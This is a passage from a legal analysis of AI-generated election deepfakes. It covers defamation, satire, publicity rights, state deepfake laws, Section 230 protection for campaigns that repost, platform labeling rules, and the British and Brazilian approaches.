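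Invented words can meet the first requirement. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court recognized that a made-up quotation can harm a speaker by suggesting they are the kind of person who would say it. But the Court also held that altered words are not false unless the change materially affects their meaning. James Talarico would therefore have a weak claim over the Republican video that made him appear to speak his own tweets. Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that Ken Paxton's ad about Talarico mixed real statements with inaccurate ones. Only the inaccurate ones could support a claim.

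The fault requirement is stricter for public figures, including candidates. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence, and the Court later extended the rule to other public figures. As in California's AB 972, actual malice means knowing or reckless falsehood, not spite. This is the hardest part to prove in most defamation cases, but it is easy to prove against a supporter who made a deepfake, because the supporter typed the instructions for the scene and knows it never took place.

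Under the common law, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they were its author, so the campaign cannot defend itself by saying that a supporter made the clip or by crediting the supporter in the caption. But this rule doesn't attribute the supporter's knowledge to the campaign, so the commissioner must prove what the people who posted the clip for the campaign knew or suspected.

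In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, and that failing to investigate is not enough by itself. A campaign that sincerely believed the clip was a leaked recording would probably win, however careless it had been. The Court limited this defense in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), where a local newspaper lost to a defeated candidate for judge because it had deliberately avoided a witness and a recording that could have disproved its story. If a staff member had written "don't ask him whether it's real," the commissioner would have strong evidence of similar deliberate avoidance.

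A campaign that knows a clip is AI-generated usually also knows that the person shown never said the words. It therefore cannot easily argue that viewers could tell the clip was fake but its own staff could not. Most campaigns argue that viewers could tell, and call the clip satire.

The campaign may also have a defense under Section 230, the federal statute that bars courts from treating a user of an online service as the publisher of someone else's content. The statute would not protect the supporter, who made the clip.

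Even when a claim is strong, American courts rarely order a speaker to take down political speech before a full hearing, and a defamation case can easily outlast the election. California and Texas also let a defendant ask the court early on to dismiss a weak lawsuit over speech, and a plaintiff who loses at that stage generally has to pay the defendant's legal fees.

### How courts recognize satire

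A defamation claim fails if no reasonable person would take the statement as fact. The best-known case is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), about a mock liquor ad in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. A line at the bottom of the page told readers not to take the ad seriously. The jury found that nobody could reasonably believe the ad, and the Supreme Court held that Falwell could not avoid that finding by suing for emotional distress instead.

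Satire can be protected even if it fools some people. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court ruled for a newspaper that invented a story about officials jailing a six-year-old over a book report. Some readers believed it, but the court asked how a reasonable reader would understand the whole article.

These cases concerned print, where readers can recognize a joke from its absurd content and deadpan style. An AI video can show a person saying absurd things with a convincing face and voice, and a viewer may see only a few seconds of it. The test still works well for Charlie Curran's Batman film, but it is harder to apply to the commissioner's clip because officials do sometimes take bribes and nothing in the scene suggests a joke.

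### People who are not candidates

The contractor in the example may be a real person too. If viewers can identify him, the clip amounts to an accusation that he paid a bribe, and he has a much better case than the commissioner. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed states to set a lower standard of fault for private people, and most states require only negligence. A jury could well find a campaign negligent for publishing a bribery accusation against a local businessman without trying to verify it. He would generally still have to prove actual malice to recover more than his actual losses.

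A flattering fake is harder to sue over. Daniel Wong's video in Fort Bend County, Texas, showed Black residents thanking him. Falsely showing someone as grateful to a politician rarely damages their reputation in the legal sense, so a defamation claim would usually fail. Many states, including California, recognize a privacy claim called false light, which covers highly offensive false portrayals even if they don't harm the person's reputation. The highest courts of Texas and Florida have rejected that claim. A Texan could still sue for misappropriation of their likeness, but would have to show that the campaign used it for the value associated with it, and the likeness of someone who isn't well known may have little value.

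Consent would defeat these claims, and Wong's campaign said that the people shown had consented. Dexter McCoy accused Wong of stealing faces, but he did not appear in the scenes that news reports described, so he probably could not sue on the residents' behalf. If a model invented a face that resembles nobody in particular, there may be no one who can sue.

### The right of publicity

The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice and likeness. It appears well suited to deepfakes because it does not depend on falsehood or damage to reputation. Byron Donalds seemed to have a similar right in mind when he said people should be able to protect their "name, image and likeness."

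But the claim developed to stop businesses from using people's faces to sell goods. California's publicity statute expressly exempts uses in connection with a political campaign, so it would not have helped Karen Bass against Curran or Spencer Pratt. Florida's statute covers uses for trade, commercial or advertising purposes. In a 2005 case about the film *The Perfect Storm*, the Florida Supreme Court held that the statute covers only works that directly promote a product or service. Donalds could argue that the Collins War Room was advertising a candidate, but a court would probably treat the video as political speech. He would have a better claim if the creator, who owns a marketing company, had used Donalds's face to advertise the company's services.

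### Claims written for deepfakes

Several states now let people sue over fake election media that depicts them. The table draws on National Law Review for Arizona's HB 2394 and on a court brief by the Campaign Legal Center (2025) for the other states.

| State | Who can sue | Who is liable | What the court can do | Effect of a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | A candidate, within two years | The publisher of the impersonation | Mainly declare that the content is fake | Weakens the claim if it makes the fake clear |
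| Michigan | The person depicted, an injured candidate, the attorney general or a group representing deceived voters | Anyone who knowingly distributes the fake within 90 days of an election, intending to harm a candidate and deceive voters | Order distribution to stop | Makes the distribution lawful |
| South Dakota | The person depicted; an injured candidate or the attorney general can seek a court order | Anyone who disseminates the fake with intent to injure a candidate | Award damages or order distribution to stop | Gives the defendant a defense |
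| Washington | The candidate depicted | The sponsor of an electioneering communication | Award damages or order distribution to stop | Gives the defendant a defense |

The commissioner's chances against the campaign depend on these definitions. In Arizona, a campaign that reposts the clip could be a "publisher," though the state's separate label law applies only to creators. In Michigan, the campaign distributes the clip, but she must prove that it knew the clip was false. Washington's claim fits a paid ad better than a free repost. New Hampshire's deepfake law protects more people, covering any identifiable person whom a deepfake is meant to embarrass, harass or defame.

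Arizona's remedy may be the most useful during a campaign, even though it usually provides no money. Courts there must rule on an emergency request within two business days. A candidate could then show voters a judge's declaration that a clip is fake, which would help even if the creator is anonymous and could never pay damages. The Campaign Legal Center described a case from 2023 in which, weeks before the Chicago mayoral election, someone anonymously posted a fake recording of candidate Paul Vallas making light of police killings. Thousands of people heard it before it was taken down, and Illinois had no law on election deepfakes.

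### Rebecca Cooke's letter to Derrick Van Orden

The best-documented defamation threat of 2026 came from the race for Wisconsin's 3rd Congressional District. The Republican incumbent, Derrick Van Orden, posted AI videos of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, on X. He made at least one of them himself with Grok, the AI model built into X, according to *AI Deepfakes Hit Wisconsin’s Most Competitive Congressional Race* (van Wagtendonk, 2026), so he could not say that he had trusted a supporter's work for that video.

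*Cooke Campaign Demands Van Orden Stop Using AI Deepfake Attack Ads* (Lehr, 2026) reports that Cooke's lawyer, Ben Stafford, sent Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter on September 30. The letter focused on an August 4 video in which an AI-generated Cooke says she is running to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and to provide free healthcare to everyone in the country illegally. Stafford called this "pure fiction" and wrote that Wisconsin's common law of defamation filled the gaps in the state's AI rules. Those rules require labels on campaign ads but do not cover ordinary social media posts.

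The campaign's spokesperson, Grace Kim, had already described an earlier video as satire and pointed out that it carried an AI notice. X automatically labels videos made with Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. The satire defense is strong for the promise of corruption, because no candidate would make such a promise. It is weaker for the healthcare line, which is a more plausible position for a candidate, and some viewers might have believed Cooke held it. Kim also said that Van Orden was "satirizing things that are grounded in reality." That may help politically, but it is risky in a defamation case because it invites viewers to take the invented words as a fair account of what Cooke thinks.

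Van Orden answered the letter with an AI video of a red duck shouting "Cease and desist!" An Eau Claire resident, Cassandra Butzler, then complained to the Wisconsin Ethics Commission that a campaign ad posted before an October 20 debate contained an unlabeled AI image of Cooke. The Madison Focal's *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image* (2026) reported no decision on the complaint and mentioned no lawsuit over the letter. Because the race was federal, Van Orden might argue that federal campaign law overrides the state's labeling rule.

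Cooke won the seat, according to CBS News' *Rebecca Cooke defeats GOP Rep. Derrick Van Orden* (2026). She could still sue, but it would be harder to show that the videos had done her much harm. In North Carolina, where no law prohibits AI in campaign ads, state senate candidate Jessica Bichler sent a similar letter to her opponent, Senator Michael Lee, in August, Walker reported.

### Vikki Goodwin's complaint against Dan Patrick

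Vikki Goodwin, a Texas state representative and the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office on September 19 over two ads from the incumbent, Dan Patrick. The ads showed an AI-generated Goodwin, in one case at a football game wearing a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas." She swore in an affidavit that she had not done or said the things depicted (Leggio, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*). Patrick's campaign removed the ads the next day, which Goodwin's communications director said looked like an admission of guilt.

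Goodwin's complaint relies on the Texas ban on deceptive deepfake videos within 30 days of an election. Thirty days before the November 3 election was October 4, two weeks after the ads came down. Goodwin counts from the start of early voting on October 19, so her window opens on September 19, the day she filed. Her reading makes some sense, since a deepfake can mislead early voters too, but the statute refers to an election, and courts generally read criminal laws narrowly. Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, said that the campaign had published nothing within the window. He also called the ads "an obvious parody," and the joke about the shirt supports that description.

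No charge or other outcome of the complaint had been reported. Prosecutors decide whether to pursue a criminal complaint, and Goodwin cannot win damages through one, but the Texas Election Code separately lets a person harmed by a violation ask a court for an injunction.

In *Ex parte Stafford* (2024), Texas's highest criminal court struck down the state's ban on misrepresenting the source of a campaign communication, the Campaign Legal Center noted. That ban still appears next to the deepfake ban in the code, but prosecutors cannot use it against a campaign that falsely credits a consultant's clip to grateful residents. The deepfake ban itself remains in force.

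### Why California's broadest ban fell

Christopher Kohls made a 2024 parody in which a synthetic Kamala Harris calls herself a deep state puppet. Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared it without the parody notice, and it drew more than 100 million views. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839, which banned people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" election content with malice. Kohls sued the same day.

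The law went well beyond defamation. It covered content "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, so a plaintiff did not have to prove actual harm. Almost anyone who received the content could sue, including people it did not depict. The law allowed satire only with a label in text at least as large as any other text in the video. In Kohls's video, that label would have covered nearly all of the picture.

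Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 in October 2024. He wrote that people could already sue for defamation and violations of privacy, so the state had less restrictive ways to deal with harmful fakes. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he struck the law down because it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker" and targets protected speech. He also invalidated AB 2655, a companion law on platforms, because it conflicted with Section 230. National Law Review, which favors Arizona's approach, argued that AB 2839 could have applied to the Pratt videos if it had still been in force.

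The Campaign Legal Center had asked Mendez to uphold AB 2839. It argued that voters have a First Amendment interest of their own in making informed choices, and that a convincing fake prevents them from judging a candidate's real words. It cited election deepfake laws in more than 20 other states as evidence of a shared and serious concern. To defend the label requirement, it cited a Ninth Circuit decision upholding a San Francisco rule that required sponsor information to fill 35 percent of a printed ad. It conceded that parts of AB 2839 could use refinement and suggested that Mendez limit the size of the label instead of striking down the whole law.

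The argument about voters is good, but it supports a label better than a ban. In one of the center's own examples, Mike Braun's 2024 campaign for governor of Indiana ran an ad with digitally altered signs behind his opponent. After reporters asked about it, the campaign replaced the ad with a labeled version, as state law required. The San Francisco case is less helpful than it looks, because a notice of who paid for an ad identifies its sponsor to voters, while a label on a parody interrupts the joke. The ruling on AB 2839 does not affect defamation law, so the commissioner in the earlier example could still sue in California.

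### The Minnesota cases

Minnesota makes it a crime to distribute realistic deepfakes made without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The ban applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and after absentee voting begins. It covers anyone who knows the content is a deepfake or recklessly disregards whether it is, so a campaign that reposts a supporter's clip could break the law.

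Kohls and X Corp., the company that runs X, have challenged Minnesota's ban in separate federal cases. In January 2025, the judge in Kohls's case refused to suspend the ban. She found that Kohls lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake to sue) because the ban covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and he presented his videos as parodies that nobody would mistake for reality. Both cases were still pending in June 2025, according to the Campaign Legal Center. The California ruling does not bind the Minnesota court, but Minnesota's ban raises a similar First Amendment question.

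### A parody without its notice

If a rival campaign had posted Kohls's video without the word "parody," as Musk did, the omission would not automatically make it defamation. The synthetic Harris makes confessions no candidate would make, and most viewers could recognize the joke from those alone.

A subtler parody, such as Curran's video of a synthetic Bass listing her accomplishments, might depend on its notice to be understood as parody. If a creator posts a similar video under the title "parody," and an opponent's campaign downloads and reuploads it with the caption "Listen to what she said," a court would judge the campaign's post as a separate publication, with its own caption and audience. The same footage could therefore be satire on the creator's account and a false statement of fact on the campaign's.

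Removing the notice would also help prove actual malice. A campaign that crops out the word "parody" has read it and knows the scene is invented, so it can't claim to have been fooled. A staff member who received the clip through a chain of supporters, with the notice already removed, could still make that claim.

The creator should be safe in most such cases. The original publisher of a defamatory statement can be liable when others predictably repeat it, but a clearly labeled parody was not defamatory to begin with, and the creator did not choose the new caption. Creators can protect themselves further by putting the label inside the picture, so that it remains when someone downloads the file. Campaigns can keep the original title and context by using the platform's repost button instead of uploading a copy.

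## Does the law that shields platforms also shield a campaign that reposts?

A campaign that reposts a supporter's clip unchanged can probably use the same defense against a defamation suit as the platform that hosts it, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act covers any "provider or user" of an online service. The defense weakens if the campaign adds its own content. No court appears to have ruled on a campaign that reposted an AI video, so the closest guidance comes from lawsuits against private individuals who shared someone else's words.

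### What the defense requires

Under the Supreme Court of New Hampshire's *Debbie Banaian v. Ann Elizabeth Bascom & a* (2022), Section 230(c)(1) shields a defendant when three elements are met. The defendant must be a provider or user of an interactive computer service, the plaintiff must be trying to hold the defendant liable as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information must have come from "another information content provider."

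In the earlier example, a supporter posted a fake clip on X of a county commissioner taking a bribe, and a rival campaign reposted it. The campaign uses X, which is an interactive computer service. The commissioner's defamation claim treats the campaign as a publisher, because she has to prove publication. Most disputes therefore concern the third element, whether the information came from another information content provider. Congress defined such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. A clip can have several providers, and a campaign that helped make the defamatory part cannot use the defense.

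Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property law but not for state criminal law, which matters in states that punish people for distributing deepfakes. It covers only online services, so it does not protect a campaign that buys television time for the clip or prints a still from it on a mailer.

### Two decisions on people who repost

The leading case is *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 2006. Ilena Rosenthal received an emailed article accusing a doctor, Terry Polevoy, of stalking a Canadian radio producer. She posted a copy in two online newsgroups that she did not run. The plaintiffs said that one of them had warned her such messages were false and that she kept republishing them. A lower court thought she could be liable, as a bookseller can be for continuing to sell a book after learning that it is libelous.

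The state supreme court disagreed. It held that a "user" is anyone who uses an online service, and that no "practical or principled distinction" separates active users from passive ones. Polevoy could sue only the source of the accusation. The judges worried that a warning would otherwise become an easy way to silence people, since anyone who disliked a post could complain and wait for a nervous user to delete it. A political rival could use such warnings against satire in the same way.

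In the New Hampshire case, a student hacked a middle school's website and altered teacher Debbie Banaian's page to suggest that she wanted sex with students and their parents. Another student tweeted a picture of the page, and others retweeted it. Banaian could not work for about six months. She argued that Congress meant "user" to cover places such as libraries and colleges that gave the public access to the early internet. The court found no case that supported this reading, rejected it, and dismissed her claims against the retweeters.

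On this reasoning, the commissioner would lose her case against the campaign even if its staff knew the clip was fake. Actual malice would not matter, because a court considers fault only if it can treat the campaign as the publisher. She could still sue the supporter, who may be anonymous or have no money.

The supreme courts of California and New Hampshire have held, for their own states, that the law protects individuals who repost. The US Supreme Court has not ruled on the question, and a campaign is a less sympathetic defendant than the students sued in New Hampshire. The California court acknowledged that individuals, unlike platforms, don't have too many posts to check. Neither does a campaign, which shares a few clips a day and pays people to choose them. In an earlier federal case, *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a dissenting judge would have denied protection to anyone who actively selects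 a defamatory item for publication. That rule would cover almost every campaign repost. The California court rejected his view because selecting material is part of publishing, and Congress had protected users from liability as publishers.

### Files sent privately, and arrangements between friends

*Batzel* also matters when supporters submit content to a campaign. A man emailed the operator of a website on museum security to accuse a woman of owning art that the Nazis may have stolen, and the operator published the message. The appeals court held that the operator's immunity depended on whether he should reasonably have known that the man did not intend the message for publication. A supporter who sends a campaign a finished video presumably wants the campaign to use it. It is less clear what the maker of the Florida clips intended, because he said he had shared them with local Republicans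 before they appeared on the Collins War Room account. If a creator shares a private joke with friends and they pass it to a campaign, the campaign may not be able to argue that the creator "provided" it for the internet.

Justice Carlos Moreno, who joined the majority in *Barrett*, wrote separately about collusion. He imagined two people who agree that one of them, who has no assets, will write a defamatory post and the other will spread it. He would not have protected the second person, because the information never really passed between independent parties. His reasoning would also deny protection to a campaign that had a volunteer post a fake so that it could pretend to find it and then share it. The rest of the court did not adopt his view.

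Paying for content does not by itself defeat the defense. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal court dismissed a defamation claim against America Online over a column by Matt Drudge, although the company paid him $3,000 a month and could ask for changes. A campaign that buys a finished clip could rely on this ruling. If it commissioned the clip and approved a script containing a false accusation, it would be partly responsible for creating the accusation.

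### Captions and edits

A caption that the campaign writes is its own speech, and this is the most firmly settled limit on the law's protection. In *La Liberte v. Reid* (2020), the federal appeals court in New York let a woman sue the television host Joy Reid over posts about a photograph. Reid had used her own words to accuse the woman of shouting slurs, rather than only passing on what others said. Goldman (2022), in *Section 230 Protects Retweeting*, notes another ruling that denied protection to a quote-tweet, a repost with the user's own comment attached, because the user had added new material.

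An ordinary caption does not usually make the campaign liable for the video as well. In *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014), another federal appeals court threw out a judgment against a website owner who had chosen which users' gossip to publish and added his own remarks. The court said he could be liable for his remarks, which the plaintiff had not called defamatory, but not for the users' posts, and that endorsing the posts did not mean he had adopted them. A campaign that writes "Wow" above the bribery clip therefore probably keeps its protection, but one that writes "Caught taking cash" has made the accusation itself and could be liable for those words.

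The caption on the Fort Bend County video added a claim that the figures were real, grateful voters. It thanked the people "who believe in me" and said, "I've been there for you when you needed a job." Raw Story's *Texas official under fire after deepfaked voter video surfaces* (2026) attributes the caption to Daniel Wong, and its use of the first person supports that. Pedler's account does not make clear whether it appeared on the campaign's post or the county Republican Party's. Whoever posted it could not blame the supporter for the claim. The claim may not have defamed anyone, but it is the part of the post for which Section 230 offers no defense.

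According to Raw Story, Wong's opponent, Dexter McCoy, made the more serious allegation that the figures in the video had the faces of people Wong's campaign paid to work at the polls, taken from selfies they sent on arrival. The campaign denied helping to make the video but did not answer questions about the allegation. The caption addresses people who "stand at the polls," which fits McCoy's account but does not prove it. If someone in the campaign supplied the selfies for the video, the campaign would have a hard time calling it entirely another person's work.

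A worker who sued over the use of their face might also avoid Section 230 through its exception for intellectual property. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that this exception covers state claims over the use of a person's likeness. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, had earlier limited the exception to federal intellectual property law. Neither ruling binds courts in Texas, which is in a different circuit.

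Courts judge edits by whether they contribute to what makes the content unlawful, a "material contribution" test the Ninth Circuit set out in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Under that opinion, an editor who fixes spelling or trims a message for length keeps the defense, but one who deletes "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork" loses it. Cropping the word "parody" out of a video looks much more like deleting "not" than like trimming, so a campaign that did this would probably lose the defense, though no court has applied the test to a missing parody notice. Adding subtitles or shortening a clip should usually be safe, unless the cut removes the part that shows it is a joke.

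### Can a state make the campaign label a repost?

Section 230 could also limit how states close the repost loophole, as Wendy Carrillo wants to do in California's label law. A campaign could object that requiring it to label reposts treats it as the publisher of the supporter's video. It could raise the same objection to laws that ban distributing deepfakes online, such as Minnesota's. X makes this argument for itself in its challenge to Minnesota's law, and Section 230 gives users the same protection as providers.

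The state could answer that it is regulating the committee's own advertising. A sponsor notice tells voters who paid, and requiring one isn't generally seen as making the sponsor liable for someone else's speech. An AI label on a committee's ad could work the same way, because the committee would be fined for omitting its own notice, not for anything the supporter said. This argument is strongest when the campaign has paid to promote the clip under its own name. It is weaker for a free repost, where only the decision to republish triggers the duty.

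Neither position has won in court. A cautious state could require the campaign to put the notice in its caption, which it controls, and leave the supporter's video alone. Even then, the campaign could argue that the state was punishing it for sharing the video without a warning.

### California's law on platforms

Section 230 clearly covers a platform that only hosts a supporter's clip. California tried to give platforms duties with AB 2655, passed in 2024, which applied to platforms with at least a million users in the state. They had to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, respond to each report within 36 hours, and remove or label content that met the law's definition within 72 hours. The removal requirement applied mainly in the 120 days before an election. A candidate who disagreed with a platform's decision could ask a court to order the content removed or labeled.

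AB 2655 applied regardless of who posted the content. Once a platform removed a clip, it also had to find and remove identical or substantially similar copies, so a campaign's upload would have come down along with the supporter's. The law would have done little for Karen Bass, though, because its definition of a candidate covered presidential, congressional and state races but not mayoral races.

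The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) declared that Section 230 overrides the law. Judge John Mendez relied on section 230(c)(1), on a provision that protects services when they give users tools to restrict objectionable material, and on the bar against inconsistent state laws. His injunction against enforcing AB 2655 protects only X and the video platform Rumble, which had sued, but his declaration applies the same reasoning to any provider. He did not decide the companies' other claims, which would still need a decision if the state wins on appeal.

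California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where X, Rumble, The Babylon Bee and others are defending the ruling (MediaPost, *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*). The state argues that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial discretion, so a penalty would punish them for breaking the law and not for a publishing decision. X replied in March 2026 that deciding whether to remove or label a user's post is a publishing decision no matter who dictates it. X seems to have the better argument, because if a state could avoid Section 230 by calling a duty mandatory, any state could require platforms to delete whatever its legislature disliked.

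A Ninth Circuit decision from August 2026 makes the Section 230 defense less useful in practice. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a case about social media addiction, the court dismissed Meta's appeal because a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects that defense. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the judges treated the statute as a defense to liability, not as a right to avoid being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that large and small services will now find it harder to end lawsuits over users' speech early. A campaign would face the same problem in a federal court in California or Arizona. If the trial judge wrongly decided that the campaign's edit counted as a material contribution,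 the campaign might have to go through a trial before it could appeal.

### Recommendation algorithms

Platforms also choose which clips to show people, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers those choices. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok had recommended a "blackout challenge" video to Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who tried the challenge and died. The Third Circuit let her mother's claims over the recommendation go ahead. Weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had described a platform's curation of posts as the platform's own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendation was therefore its own speech, not only information that someone else provided.

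Other courts have not followed it. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook from claims that its ranking system had radicalized the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The judges saw ranking as part of publishing. A New York appeals court reached a similar result that year in *Patterson v. Meta*, about a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, and added that if recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them. The Ninth Circuit could have ruled on Section 230's scope in Meta's appeal but did not reach the merits, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs.

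Suppose TikTok recommends the bribery clip to thousands of people in Pennsylvania, where *Anderson* binds federal courts. The commissioner could get past Section 230 there, but she would still have to show that someone at TikTok knew the clip was fake or seriously doubted it. That would be very hard to prove when an automated system ranks millions of videos. The contractor in the clip is a private person and would usually need to show only negligence, so *Anderson* would help him more than it would help a candidate.

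The reasoning in *Anderson* may be a greater legal risk to campaigns than to platforms. If a ranking system's choice of a video counts as the company's own speech, a press secretary's choice of one would seem to count as the campaign's. Taken that far, *Anderson* would contradict *Barrett* and *Banaian*. The Third Circuit did not discuss people who repost, and it might not go that far. But a candidate suing a rival over a repost would have a better chance with this argument in Philadelphia than in Los Angeles.

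### When the platform also makes the video

X hosts and recommends posts and offers Grok, which generates videos. Google and Meta also provide generators alongside their social platforms. Derrick Van Orden made at least one of his videos of Rebecca Cooke with Grok and published it on X. X can use Section 230 as the host of that post, but it has a much weaker case as the company behind the generator, because it was arguably responsible "in part" for creating the video.

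Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, suggesting that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of the House, have also said that it should not cover generative AI. These remarks do not bind courts, which have said little about the question.

The companies' best reply is that a generator is a tool and the user decides what it makes. If a user types the exact sentence that a synthetic candidate will speak, the false words come from the user. But viewers believe a deepfake because of the face and voice, which the model supplies. Under the material contribution test, a court could find that this realism helps make the clip unlawful. The company's defense is even weaker if the user asks only for "a funny ad about her corruption" and the model writes a confession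 for the candidate to speak. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the company was at fault, and a company rarely knows about any one video.

A user might also claim that Grok's maker is the "other" provider and that the user only passed on its work. That argument should fail, because someone who asks for a false scene is at least partly responsible for creating it. A supporter or staff member who generates a video is therefore its creator, whichever company made the software.

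### The platforms' own labeling rules

Platforms can set stricter rules than a state can impose on them. Section 230 and the First Amendment also make it hard for a campaign to sue a platform that labels or removes its post. The table describes the companies' published rules as of 2025, and the companies revise them often.

| Platform | Ordinary posts | Paid political ads |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook, Instagram) | The person posting must label photorealistic video and realistic audio made or altered with AI; Meta also adds labels when it detects AI | The advertiser must disclose realistic fakes, including people who do not exist |
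| YouTube | The uploader must disclose realistic altered or synthetic content; labels are more prominent on topics such as elections | Google requires election advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic people or events |
| TikTok | The person posting must label realistic AI content; TikTok bans some fakes of public figures, such as invented endorsements | Not allowed, including payments to creators for political content |
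| X | No general duty to label; users may not share deceptive synthetic media likely to cause serious confusion or harm | Allowed in the United States, subject to rules against deception |

None of the four platforms has a separate labeling rule for a campaign that shares a supporter's video. When a campaign uses the repost button, viewers normally see the original post with any label it carries. When it downloads the video and uploads a copy, the campaign becomes the poster, and on Meta, YouTube and TikTok it is responsible for labeling the copy. The platform may not detect the copy on its own if the download has lost its provenance data, the metadata or watermark that records how the file was made.

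Wong's campaign uploaded its file to Facebook. Under Meta's rule, the campaign should have labeled the video because the scenes were photorealistic, even though Texas law put the duty on the video's maker. If the campaign had also paid to promote the post, it would have had to make the advertiser's disclosure. Neither the labeling rule nor the advertiser's disclosure rule depends on who made the video or whether the people shown had consented.

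X's rule is the only one of the four written mainly around sharing, so it can apply to a campaign that reposts a video it didn't make. But it depends on X deciding that the video is deceptive and harmful, and in 2024 critics said Elon Musk had broken it by sharing the parody of Kamala Harris without its disclaimer. In practice, X relies heavily on community notes, which users write and rate. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes and Super PACs* reports that users added a note to the National Republican Senatorial Committee's video of James Talarico that read "AI-generated (deepfake), not Talarico speaking." X can also show a note about a video on other posts containing the same file, so a warning on a supporter's post may reappear when a campaign uploads the clip.

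## How do Britain, Brazil and the European Union treat shared content?

In Britain, a candidate who shares a supporter's AI video must usually add their own name and address. In Brazil, a candidate can lose their candidacy for sharing one. In the European Union, the candidate usually has no legal duty to viewers. The result is similar in California, but for different legal reasons.

A hypothetical case shows how the three systems differ. A volunteer makes a realistic AI video of a rival candidate telling donors she will close the local hospital, which she never said. The volunteer, who is unpaid and acting alone, posts it on a personal account two weeks before the vote. The candidate the volunteer supports then reposts it unchanged.

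### Britain: the candidate adds an imprint

British campaign material must carry an "imprint" with the name and postal address of its promoter and of anyone the promoter is acting for. This rule has long applied to printed leaflets, and the *Elections Act 2022* extended it to digital material throughout the United Kingdom from November 2023. The Act defines the promoter as "the person causing the material to be published," which describes both the volunteer who first posts a video and a candidate who reposts it.

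In Britain, anyone who pays to publish a political ad online needs an imprint. Unpaid posts need one only if they are about an election, referendum or recall petition and come from certain promoters. Local Government Lawyer lists these as candidates, people who have announced that they will stand, parties, recognised third-party campaigners and elected representatives, including councillors. Private individuals are not on the list, so the candidate needs an imprint for the hospital video but the volunteer does not.

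According to guidance from the Electoral Commission, the UK's elections regulator, someone who shares material that already has a correct imprint does not need to add another unless they materially alter it. If the material has no imprint, a candidate or party that shares it must add one. The Local Government Association warns councillors that republishing posts older than the imprint law can bring them into scope. Promoters must also make sure their imprints stay with the material when it is shared. If the details cannot reasonably fit in the material, promoters may put them behind a link, but the link must still work when someone else republishes the material unaltered.

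A plain repost of the hospital video would lead viewers back to the volunteer's profile, which has no imprint. The candidate would be safer quoting the post and putting the imprint in the added text.

The imprint shows voters that the candidate is promoting the video, but not that AI made it or that the rival never spoke those words. An older offence covers false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, but an invented hospital policy probably isn't covered. The imprint rules allow the candidate to keep the video online with a name and address attached.

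### Brazil: the candidate should have checked

Brazil's highest electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, writes detailed campaign rules and judges disputes about them. Under Article 9 of its *Resolução nº 23.610* (2019), a campaign that uses any content, including content from third parties, is presumed to have checked that the content is reasonably reliable. Saying that a supporter made it is therefore not a defence. The candidate's rival can claim a right of reply, and the candidate may face criminal liability. This gives campaigns a reason to check videos, unlike California's AB 972, which discourages checking.

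The court added two rules on AI in 2024. Article 9-B requires whoever is responsible for campaign material made with AI to state prominently that it is fabricated or manipulated, and to name the technology. Article 9-C bans deepfakes, meaning synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person to help or harm a candidacy. The ban applies even if the person consented or the material is labelled.

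The hospital video breaks Article 9-C, so a court could order the candidate to remove it. Under the same article, a candidate can also lose their registration, or their office if they have already won, though courts reserve this for serious cases. A related rule that the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2026) revised in March treats the unlawful use of synthetic content as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, as abuse of political and economic power.

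The volunteer has less protection in Brazil than in Britain. Brazilian rules let identifiable voters speak freely online unless they attack a candidate's honour or image or spread facts they know to be false. The volunteer invented the hospital remark, so the exception applies and a court could order the original post removed as well. The volunteer could also be prosecuted, because producing a video with false content about candidates carries the same criminal penalties as spreading the falsehoods.

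### Brazil's 2026 amendments

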